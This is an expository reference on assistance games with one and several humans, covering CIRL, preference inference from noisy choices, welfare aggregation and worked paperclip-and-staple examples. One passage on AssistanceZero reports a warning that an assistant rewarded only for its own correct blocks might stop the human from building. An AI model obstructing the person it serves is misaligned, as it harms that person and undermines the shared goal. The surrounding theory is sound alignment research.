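# Assistance games with several humans: their formal structure

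## Background: games, private information and learning what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI assistant that works for people without initially knowing what they want. Each person, also called a principal, has a private reward parameter θ, a number or list of numbers that determines how good every outcome is for that person. The assistant cannot see θ, so it infers something about θ from what people do and acts on that inference. With one person, the assistant and the person receive the same payoff. With several people who want different things, the assistant has to weigh their interests against each other, and each person has a reason to influence what the assistant infers in their own favour.

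### One decision-maker

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a single decision-maker who acts repeatedly in a world that changes partly by chance. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having four parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores what happens. For example, a houseplant's soil is dry or moist, and each day its owner waters it or waits. The transition function gives the chance of dry soil tomorrow, and the reward is the plant's health minus the effort of watering. "Markov" means that the chance of dry soil tomorrow depends only on today's soil and today's choice. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, such as "water when dry", and solving the process means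 finding the policy with the highest average total reward.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the decision-maker does not see the state, only some evidence about it, and so has to act on a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in. Suppose the plant's health depends on the roots but the owner sees only the surface. The owner starts out thinking dry and moist roots equally likely. A dry surface appears nine times in ten over dry roots and three times in ten over moist ones, so the sight of a dry surface lifts the probability of dry roots from 50% to 75%. Say that watering dry roots is worth 10, watering moist ones costs 20 because they rot, and waiting is worth 0. At 50% watering has an expected value of −5 and the owner should wait; at 75% the value is +2.5 and the owner should water. A finger pushed into the soil would settle the question and raise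 the expected value to 7.5, so it is worth the trouble if the trouble costs less than 5. (The numbers and calculations in this example, and in the later ones that name no source, are this reference's own.)

An action that yields no immediate reward can therefore be the right choice because of the information it reveals. Assistance models use the same framework, with θ as part of the hidden state.

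### Several decision-makers

A Markov game generalizes an MDP to more than one player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define it as a collection of ordinary games. The players play one of these games, and their joint actions, together with chance, determine which one they play next. Each player has a separate payoff function. For example, two flatmates who share a kitchen each decide every evening whether to wash up. The state of the kitchen the next day depends on both choices, and the flatmates may mind the mess to different degrees.

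A single round of a game with two players and two actions each can be shown in a small table. In a common-payoff game, every combination of actions gives all players the same payoff as each other. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example has two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff of the player who chooses the column.

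| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers have nothing to quarrel about. Their only difficulty is to end up on the same side.

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs may differ without being strictly opposed. The textbook example is a couple who would much rather go to the cinema together than apart but disagree about the film. The wife, who chooses the row, prefers the thriller, and the husband, who chooses the column, prefers the romance.

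| | Thriller | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Romance | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

As *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* points out, a common-payoff game always has a joint strategy that gives every player at least as much as any other joint strategy would. The change from the first table to the second removes this useful property. The couple have no such strategy, because what is best for her is second best for him.

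A game can have both private information and several players. If the players see the state imperfectly, the model is a decentralised POMDP when they share one reward and a partially observable stochastic game when each has a separate reward. Gori and colleagues note that partially observable stochastic games are often computationally intractable unless the modeller adds simplifying assumptions, such as that one player's policy is known.

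### What counts as a solution

The meaning of "solve" is obvious with one decision-maker but not with several, because the best thing for one player to do depends on what the others do. Game theorists call a criterion for what counts as a solution a solution concept. Gori and colleagues list some candidates: the highest average reward over all players, rewards that are not too unequal, or policies that nobody wants to depart from.

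Most of them start from the best response, a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others. If the husband is certain to be at the thriller, the wife's best response is to go there too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player would gain by changing alone. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right.

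The couple also have two equilibria in which neither randomises, one at each film, and a third in which both do. Shoham and Leyton-Brown calculate that in the third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Both would do better seeing either film together, but neither can improve their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but it may have several, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

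A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the others do. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people share a network, and each runs software that either slows down when the line is congested (the correct version) or does not (the defective version). If both run the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each has a delay of 3. If only one runs the defective version, that person has no delay and the other has a delay of 4. The defective version is better for each person whichever version the other runs, since 0 is less than 1 and 3 is less than 4. Both therefore choose it, and each has a delay of 3 milliseconds when both could have had 1.

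A player with a dominant strategy can ignore what the other players know, want or intend. This makes dominant strategies attractive to people who design rules for others, but they are rare in games that nobody designed.

### Players with private types

In all these tables, every player knows everyone's payoffs. A Bayesian game drops that assumption and gives each player a type, which is whatever that player alone knows, typically their own payoffs. The players share a prior, a probability distribution over all combinations of types. In an assistance game, a person's θ serves as their type.

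In a game with private information, a player's strategy gives an action for every type the player could have, because the other players cannot see the actual type and must consider all the possibilities. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, with payoffs averaged over the types the others might have.

Suppose the husband is equally likely to be one of two types. The sociable type has the payoffs in the table. The unsociable type has had enough company for one day, and gets 2 from the romance alone, 1 from the thriller alone and 0 from any film with his wife. She knows the odds but not which type he is. In one equilibrium she goes to the thriller, the sociable type joins her and the unsociable type goes to the romance. Her expected payoff is 1 (half of 2), and switching to the romance would reduce it to 1/2, so she stays. There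 is no such equilibrium with her at the romance, because the sociable type would join her, the unsociable type would go to the thriller, and she would do better to switch. When the payoffs were known, meeting at either film was an equilibrium, but when the husband's type is private, only one equilibrium without randomising remains.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the shared prior a substantive assumption that limits where the theory applies, though most work in game theory makes it. Games in which players move in turn and learn from one another's moves need a stricter concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies what players believe after each move.

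### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses planning, which starts from a reward and works out what to do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's definition from 2000: from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time, determine the reward function that the actor is optimising. For example, a robot that observes someone making coffee every morning can infer that this person wants coffee. The robot should then bring them coffee rather than adopt the goal of having coffee itself.

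A person's behaviour alone does not determine their reward. Someone who always makes coffee may love coffee or dislike tea, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume how rewards produce choices. Assuming that people always choose optimally is too strict for real data, because they sometimes pick the worse option.

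The common choice is a noisy one. If a person with reward function r picks from a set of options, the probability of option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)):

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over all available options c′.

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, the person picks at random at β = 0, takes coffee 73% of the time at β = 1, and takes it about 95% of the time at β = 3. As β goes to infinity, the probability that they take coffee approaches 100%.

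An observer can use this rule with Bayes' theorem to infer a person's reward from their choices, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The observer multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the observer thinks the person is equally likely to be a coffee drinker (reward 1 for coffee, 0 for tea) or a tea drinker (the reverse). With β = 1, seeing the person choose coffee once raises the probability of a coffee drinker to 73%, and seeing it a second time raises it to 88%. With β = 3, the first choice raises it to 95%. In the limit of infinite β, a choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward under which another option would have been better.

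Jeon and colleagues apply the same rule to evidence ranging from full demonstrations of a task to a person switching a robot off. In each case, the observer has to decide which options the person was choosing among. Nobody lists these options for a demonstration, and a wrong guess about them leads to a wrong inference about the reward.

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option, but that their valuations carry random shocks of a particular kind. To an outsider, this person looks the same as a noisy chooser. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the rule from axioms, the main one being that the relative preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. He uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose, so his theorem is not evidence that people choose this way. He also notes that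 the main axiom fails when options resemble each other. For example, if tea and coffee have equal reward, the rule gives each a probability of 50%. Adding a second, identical pot of coffee raises the total probability of choosing coffee to two thirds, though nothing about the person has changed.

β is awkward too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that standard methods treat it as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback, and proposes to vary it so that less trustworthy answers count for less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) takes up people who are still finding out what they like. Their early choices follow a mistaken estimate of their own reward, and the noisy-choice rule with a fixed β has no place for that, so the paper adds an assumption that the estimate improves over time.

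Another limitation, which bears directly on assistance, is that classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task as though no one were learning from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this leaves out teaching. It also leaves out the possibility that the person misleads the learner.

### Several payoffs, one number

An assistant with several principals needs a rule for trading off their payoffs. A social welfare function, written W, combines everyone's payoffs into one number for the assistant to maximise. The usual choice is the sum. In the bandit game in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), for example, people first demonstrate which options they like, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Another choice is the minimum, the payoff of whoever does worst.

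Maximising the sum of people's payoffs and maximising the smallest payoff can lead to different choices. For example, an assistant might be choosing dinner for two people, where curry gives them payoffs of 10 and 1 and pasta gives them 5 and 4. Curry has the higher sum (11 against 9), but pasta has the higher minimum (4 against 1).

Both rules need the payoffs to be on a common scale, which the theory so far doesn't supply. Multiplying a person's utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown stress when they warn against simply adding utilities. For example, if we multiply the second diner's payoffs by ten, curry gives 10 and 10 and pasta gives 5 and 40. Her preferences are the same, but the sum now favours pasta and the minimum favours curry. Observing people's choices doesn't supply a common scale either, because only the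 product of β and the reward matters in the noisy-choice rule. A person with large rewards and a low β can behave exactly like one with small rewards and a high β. Adding up inferred rewards therefore requires an assumption about how different people's scales compare.

### Five questions for every model

Papers on assistance games with several humans share much of their vocabulary, so the differences between the games are easy to miss. Five questions make these differences clear.

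1. Who acts, and when? The humans may act only at the start, while the assistant learns, or throughout.
2. Who knows what? The assistant never sees θ directly, but the humans may or may not know each other's, and they may or may not share a prior.
3. Who receives what payoff? The assistant's payoff may be one human's reward or some W of several, and the humans' payoffs may coincide or conflict.
4. Is the assistant committed, that is, does it fix its responses before the humans act, or does it choose afterwards whatever then looks best?
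5. Which solution concept does the model use? A result about the best joint policy assumes that the players coordinate. One about Nash or Bayesian Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly anticipates how the others will play, and one about dominant strategies needs no such assumption.

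## One human and one assistant: the common-payoff game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the standard formal model of one assistant working for one human, and the models with several humans build on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and most later papers call it an assistance game. It is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, in which only the human sees the reward parameter θ.

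### The definition

A CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The right-hand column below lists each element for an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an assistant helps a human make office supplies. A pair such as (2, 0) means two paperclips and no staples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world, which both players see | the human's stock of each item, and the round |
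| A_H | the human's actions | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) |
| A_R | the assistant's actions | (90, 0), (50, 50) or (0, 90) |
| T | probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | new items join the stock |
| Θ | possible reward parameters | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | reward, given the state, both actions and θ | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
| P₀ | prior over the first state and θ | θ uniform between 0 and 1 |
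| γ | discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 1, so both rounds count in full |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout the game. In each round both players see the state and choose their actions, each sees what the other did, and both receive the reward. T then determines the next state.

The assistant's policy can depend only on past states and actions. The reward counts towards its payoff, but the assistant cannot read it off as a number, since that could give θ away. The human's policy can depend on the same history and also on θ. (CIRL takes for granted that she knows her own θ. A later variant, the assistive bandit, has a human who is still finding out what she likes.)

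An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over P₀. The human teaches and the assistant learns when doing so raises their shared reward, although the definition requires neither.

### From two players to one planner

A CIRL game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a proof from 2000 that decentralised POMDPs are NEXP-complete in general, which puts them among the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. Each player must allow for everything the other might have seen privately, and the number of possibilities grows with every round.

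CIRL games avoid the worst of this through a construction from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) replaces the players with a fictitious coordinator who sees only the information they all share. The coordinator therefore can't choose actions based on what a player privately knows, so it gives each player a prescription, a map from that player's private information to an action.

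1. The coordinator starts with the prior P₀ as its belief about θ.
2. In each round it looks at the state and its belief, then chooses a map δ from Θ to A_H for the human. The assistant has no private information, so it gets a plain action.
3. The human looks up her own θ in δ and takes the action listed there. The coordinator sees the action but not θ.
4. The coordinator rules out every θ for which δ lists a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one.
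5. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator returns to step 2.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker who observes only part of the state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| · |Θ| possible values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every policy pair in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same expected reward, so solving the POMDP solves the game.

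In the general problem, the coordinator has far more to track than in CIRL, because its belief has to cover both the state of the world and every player's private memory (*Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, 2019). Suppose two players each privately see a coin toss every round. After 20 rounds, each has about a million possible memories, which makes about a trillion combinations. In a CIRL game with ten possible values of θ, there are still at most ten possibilities in the twentieth round.

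The assistant sees everything the coordinator sees, so if it also knows δ, it has the same belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair in which both players' behaviour depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief, though the human's also depends on θ. The belief is called a sufficient statistic because the assistant can forget the rest of the history and still play optimally.

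The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among whole maps. If θ could take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1, the human in the office-supplies game would have 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible maps.

The reduction also assumes that both players can be told what to do in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They concede that nobody can program a person to follow a coordination policy, but suggest the solution might help train people to teach better.

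### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game has two rounds. The human acts alone in the first round, the learning phase, and the assistant acts alone in the second, the deployment phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the optimal equilibrium, but the derivation and expected totals below are this reference's own.

It is easiest to start with the assistant. Let m be the mean of its belief about θ after it has seen the human's action. The reward is linear in θ, so only m matters. The assistant's three options have these expected rewards:

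- (0, 90) gives 90(1 − m)
- (50, 50) gives 50
- (90, 0) gives 90m

Making only staples beats the even mix when 90(1 − m) > 50, that is, m < 4/9. Making only paperclips beats the even mix when 90m > 50, that is, m > 5/9. When m is between 4/9 and 5/9, the assistant makes 50 of each.

Now suppose the human ignores the assistant and maximises her own first-round reward, as classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes. She gets 2(1 − θ) from two staples, 1 from one of each and 2θ from two paperclips. She makes staples if θ is below 1/2 and paperclips if it is above, and might make one of each only at exactly 1/2. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and makes 90 staples.

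This works badly for a human with θ = 0.49. She is almost indifferent between the two items, so 50 of each are worth more to her than 90 staples. If she makes two staples, she gets 1.02 at once and 45.9 from the assistant, 46.92 in total. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1 at once, but the assistant infers that θ is near 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which gives her another 50, for a total of 51.

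The same comparison gives the exact range of θ for which she should make one of each. Making two staples leads to 90 more, for a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to a total of 51, which is better when 92(1 − θ) < 51, or θ > 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when 92θ < 51, or θ < 51/92. So the human makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554).

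We must also check that the assistant has no reason to respond differently. After two staples, the assistant now infers that θ lies between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, which is below 4/9. The mean is 1/2 after one of each and about 0.78 after two paperclips. The assistant's best responses are unchanged, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The human's cut-off of 41/92 is slightly above the assistant's threshold of 4/9. If θ falls between them, she would prefer the assistant to make 50 of each, but the benefit is smaller than what she would lose by signalling this.

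Teaching raises the expected total only slightly in this game, because it affects few values of θ. The expected total is 69 with expert behaviour followed by standard inference, and about 69.27 in the teaching equilibrium. If the assistant could see θ, the expected total would be about 69.28, so the human's small sacrifice recovers nearly all the value the pair loses because only she knows θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the task, and the robot then starts from a random place and steers itself. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. An instructive demonstration also visits other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot estimated the reward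 more accurately and behaved better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

The robot in this experiment used standard inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the demonstration as ordinary noisy-optimal behaviour. The human did best when the robot assumed an intermediate rationality parameter. If the parameter is very low, the robot learns almost nothing from the demonstration, and if it is very high, the robot expects the same path under many different rewards, so the human cannot show it which reward is hers.

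### Why an optimal pair is an equilibrium, and why that may not be enough

When the human and the assistant share a payoff, an optimal pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains why. If one player changes strategy, the result is another pair, whose payoff cannot be higher than the optimal pair's, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The human influences the assistant's inference, but any influence that benefits her also benefits the assistant.

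There can be other equilibria. Suppose the assistant takes two paperclips to mean "make staples" and two staples to mean "make paperclips". The human's best response is then to reverse her signals too. She makes two paperclips if θ is below 39/88, two staples if it is above 49/88, and one of each in between. Given her behaviour, the backwards reading is the assistant's best response. Neither can gain by changing alone, though both would do better if they switched together.

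| How the two play | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Assistant ignores the human and makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| Human acts as an expert, assistant infers | 69.0 |
| Both use the ordinary code, with teaching | 69.3 |
| Both use the backward code | 68.3 |
| Human uses the ordinary code, assistant the backward one | 24.8 |

If both players use the backward code, they lose only about 1 in payoff. If they use different codes, they lose far more and end up much worse off than if the assistant had ignored the human. In this game the ordinary code is the obvious choice, because making paperclips is a sensible thing for a paperclip-lover to do. Where actions have no such natural meaning, a shared payoff gives the players a reason to agree on a code but does not determine which one.

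### Faster planning and less rational humans

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later kept the shared payoff but made the game easier to solve. Their paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search through all the human's maps. In a Bellman update, a planner works backwards from the end of a task and calculates the value of acting now from the value of what can follow. The original reduction does this for |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| combinations of a map and an assistant action.

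Malik and colleagues use the fact that the human knows the state. Once the planner has fixed how the assistant would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each θ directly, so it needs to search only over the assistant's |A_R| actions. The planner can use the values it has stored for the assistant for the human too, because the two have the same reward. The resulting policy is still optimal.

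They tested their method on a cooking task in which the human wants one of several recipes and the assistant doesn't know which. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 394.5 seconds and their method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes the standard method ran out of memory, while their method handled six in about 0.3 seconds.

The update also allows for humans who make mistakes. The planner needs only a rule, such as the noisy-choice rule, that gives the probability of each human action from its long-run value. These values must include the assistant's future responses, so a human who makes mistakes can still teach the assistant, though imperfectly.

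In the solutions, the human sometimes teaches the assistant in odd-looking ways. Suppose she wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). She starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but bread or meat would fit both recipes, and an assistant that expects tomatoes for soup can infer from her inaction that she wants a sandwich.

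This relies on the human teaching the assistant. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, averaged over the human models used to train the assistant, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught in this way. When she acted as though alone, they did so about 70% of the time if she was fully rational and 40% if she was not. Malik and colleagues also found some signs of teaching in a pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary.

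### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

The cooking task has a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem, building houses in a version of the video game *Minecraft*. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house, θ, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Both players receive +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one, whichever of them did it.

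Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response to it, rather than for an optimal pair. The problem is again a POMDP, because a human whose behaviour is fixed is part of the environment. This approach does not assume that someone can instruct the human, but the assistant's success now depends on how closely the model resembles real people. Their model combines imitation of recorded human play with planning towards the goal.

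PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, did poorly. It had to learn both to guess the blueprint and to act on its guesses from the same noisy reward, and early in training it mostly learned that placing blocks is usually a mistake. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. Separate parts of its neural network predict the blueprint and the human's next action. A search algorithm then uses these predictions to plan, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero plans its moves.

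In tests on new houses with the final human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human model's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. If a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks.

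In one attempt to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the shared payoff with a reward only for the assistant's own correct blocks. This made the learning signal less noisy, but they warn that it no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

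Two papers from July 2026 revisit how the human and the assistant come to understand each other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which the players can work out an optimal code without a long calculation. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, when it is the human's turn, the first shape needs two more at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

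Suppose the human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone learns little from this, because someone who wanted the second shape might have done the same. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, its posterior probability is at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. With b = 1/4 this is 0.4, so the robot builds the second shape. Placing her block on top would not help either, so she gets the wrong shape whatever she does.

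The proposed solution adds one round of reasoning. A human who anticipates this robot's response has a reason to choose the side for the first shape and the top for the second, even if the choice changes the robot's behaviour only very slightly. A second robot, which expects the human to reason this way, treats a block at the side as a clear sign of the first shape. In the limit of perfect rationality, the probability it assigns to that shape goes to 1 from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible, meaning that the human can steer it to any goal from any such prior.

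They prove that one such round produces an optimal equilibrium if the game is action-separable. This requires that the human's best signals for different goals never overlap and that signalling doesn't lower her payoff. The office-supplies game meets neither condition. It has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, so different values must share an action, and most humans who choose the mixed action lose a little payoff by doing so.

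A known weakness of robots that infer so much from an action is that the human may not have meant anything by it. Someone who wants the second shape and isn't thinking about the robot might well place her first block at the side, and the robot would misread her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives the human more control over the outcome even if its model of her is inaccurate. Their evidence is the block-building example, which has no human participants.

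### Learning a code by playing

The other July paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), does not assume that the players start with a code. It studies a human and an assistant who play a one-round game T times. In each round the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Unlike the assistant in CIRL, this one observes the reward after each round, so it can learn by trial and error which response suits which action.

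They measure success by assistance regret, which is α times the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, minus the reward the players actually received. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, they give efficient algorithms whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

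The human simulates a central planner that chooses policies for both players, and she follows her half of the plan. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. This works because the planner rarely changes the policies and the assistant adapts quickly when it does. If the two share a codebook from the start, the human can encode the assistant's new policy in a sequence of actions, and the regret over T rounds falls to roughly √T. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret from 1,000 to 100. Whether √T can be reached without a codebook is an open question.

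The factor of 63% is the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee unless RP = NP, which computer scientists generally believe is false. The proof uses games in which the human's actions are pure signals. Each assistant action satisfies some values of θ and not others. A human with k signals can prompt at most k different assistant actions, so the players must find the k actions that together satisfy as many values of θ as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum is NP-hard. So finding a nearly optimal pair can be intractable even when the players have identical payoffs.

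The positive results also require the sequence of θ values to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each θ in response to the play so far, the regret could grow in proportion to T.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in common-interest games, the optimal equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium. If the assistant commits to its half of an optimal pair, the human's best response gives both the highest possible payoff, and the same is true if the human leads. An assistant that can commit in advance therefore can't get a higher payoff than one that coordinates perfectly with the human, although commitment could still help them settle on a code.

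This equivalence depends on the players sharing one payoff, as do the coordinator and the argument that an optimal pair is an equilibrium. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested studying an assistant that maximises the collective utility of several humans with competing objectives. They compared the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who may gain by misreporting what they want.

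## Two humans who disagree: why a single planning problem no longer suffices

In an assistance game with N humans, each human has their own actions, reward parameter and reward, and the assistant works for some combination of the rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues only suggested this extension of CIRL. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues described the general game in words and wrote out two special cases. In one, people demonstrate a task before the assistant takes over, and in the other they choose among options with fixed payoffs. In a second paper, from December 2020, they wrote out only the demonstration case, although the subtitle includes the word "Definition". This reference therefore assembles the general definition from the parts of CIRL and these two papers.

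### The game with N humans

The game is a tuple ⟨S, {A₁, …, A_N, A_R}, T, {Θ₁, …, Θ_N, R₁, …, R_N}, W, P₀, γ⟩. The right-hand column extends the office-supplies game to two humans.

| Symbol | Meaning | Office supplies for two |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world, which everyone sees | the stocks of each item, and the round |
| A₁, …, A_N | each human's actions | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) for each |
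| A_R | the assistant's actions | (90, 0), (50, 50) or (0, 90) |
| T | probability of each next state, given the state and all actions | new items join the stocks |
| Θ₁, …, Θ_N | each human's possible reward parameters | every number from 0 to 1 |
| R₁, …, R_N | each human's reward, given the state, all actions and θᵢ | θᵢ per paperclip and 1 − θᵢ per staple |
| W | the assistant's reward, given all the humans' rewards | R₁ + R₂ |
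| P₀ | prior over the first state and all the θs | θ₁ and θ₂ independent and uniform |
| γ | discount factor | 1 |

In the two-human version, each human keeps the two items they make, and the assistant's output goes into a shared cupboard. Both humans therefore value everything the assistant makes, each at their own rates.

Everyone knows P₀. Human i also knows θᵢ but not the other humans' parameters, and the assistant knows none of the parameters. The rounds proceed as in CIRL, with all states and actions public, and the assistant again can't observe its reward.

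In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues applied W to the humans' rewards in each state, and in their December 2020 paper they applied it to the humans' total rewards over a whole sequence of actions. The two methods agree if W is the sum but may differ if W is the minimum. Suppose one human gets 10 today and 0 tomorrow, and another gets 0 today and 10 tomorrow. Each human's total is 10, so the minimum of the totals is 10, but the daily minimums add up to 0.

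The tuple doesn't specify whether the assistant commits to its responses in advance. Until the next section, we assume that it makes no commitment and waits for the humans to act, then does whatever looks best for W.

### Several humans with the same payoff

Having several humans causes no problem if they all want the same thing. Suppose two parents are planning a party for their daughter. One knows which cake she wants and the other knows which friends she wants to invite, and both care only about how much she enjoys the party. The reward depends on both parents' θs, but it is the same for everybody. The sum of the parents' rewards is twice that reward, so an assistant that maximizes the sum has the same goal as the parents.

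In this case the coordinator from the one-human game still works, with one map for each human. Its hidden state is now (s, θ₁, …, θ_N), which has |S| · |Θ₁| · … · |Θ_N| possible values. Three humans with eleven possible values of θ each give 1,331 hidden states for every state of the world. This number grows quickly with the number of humans but not with the number of rounds, because nobody learns anything private after the start. The number of choices open to the coordinator grows faster. In the office-supplies game with eleven values of θ, there are 177,147 maps for one human and about 31 billion pairs of maps for two.

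A real group has no coordinator to hand out maps. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) explains why a team can manage without one. It first assumes that every player can see the maps the others have used so far, and finds the best plan under that assumption. It then drops the assumption. The team does just as well as long as everyone follows the plan, because each player can then work out the others' maps from the public history.

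This last step fails when the players have different payoffs. The versions with and without visible maps give the same payoffs while everyone follows the plan, but not when someone departs from it. The others notice the departure and adjust if they can see the maps, but may misinterpret what they see if only actions are visible. An equilibrium has to rule out gains from departing, so an equilibrium of the version with visible maps need not be an equilibrium of the version without them, as Nayyar and colleagues point out.

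### Paperclips and staples for two

Suppose Ada has θ = 0.48 and Ben has θ = 0.2. Ada is almost indifferent between paperclips and staples, and Ben strongly prefers staples. The assistant interprets each person's action as it would in the one-human equilibrium. It estimates θ to be about 0.22 if the person makes two staples, 0.5 if they make one of each, and about 0.78 if they make two paperclips.

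The assistant maximises the sum of the payoffs, so it applies the one-human thresholds, 4/9 and 5/9, to the average of its two estimates. Ben makes two staples. The last three columns show the value of the assistant's output.

| Ada makes | Estimates for Ada and Ben | Average | Assistant makes | Ada | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of each | 0.50 and 0.22 | 0.36 | 90 staples | 46.8 | 72 | 118.8 |
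| two paperclips | 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |

By making two paperclips, Ada gains 3.2 from the assistant's output but loses 0.04 on her own two items, which are worth 0.96 to her instead of 1. Ben loses 22, and the sum falls from 118.8 to 100.

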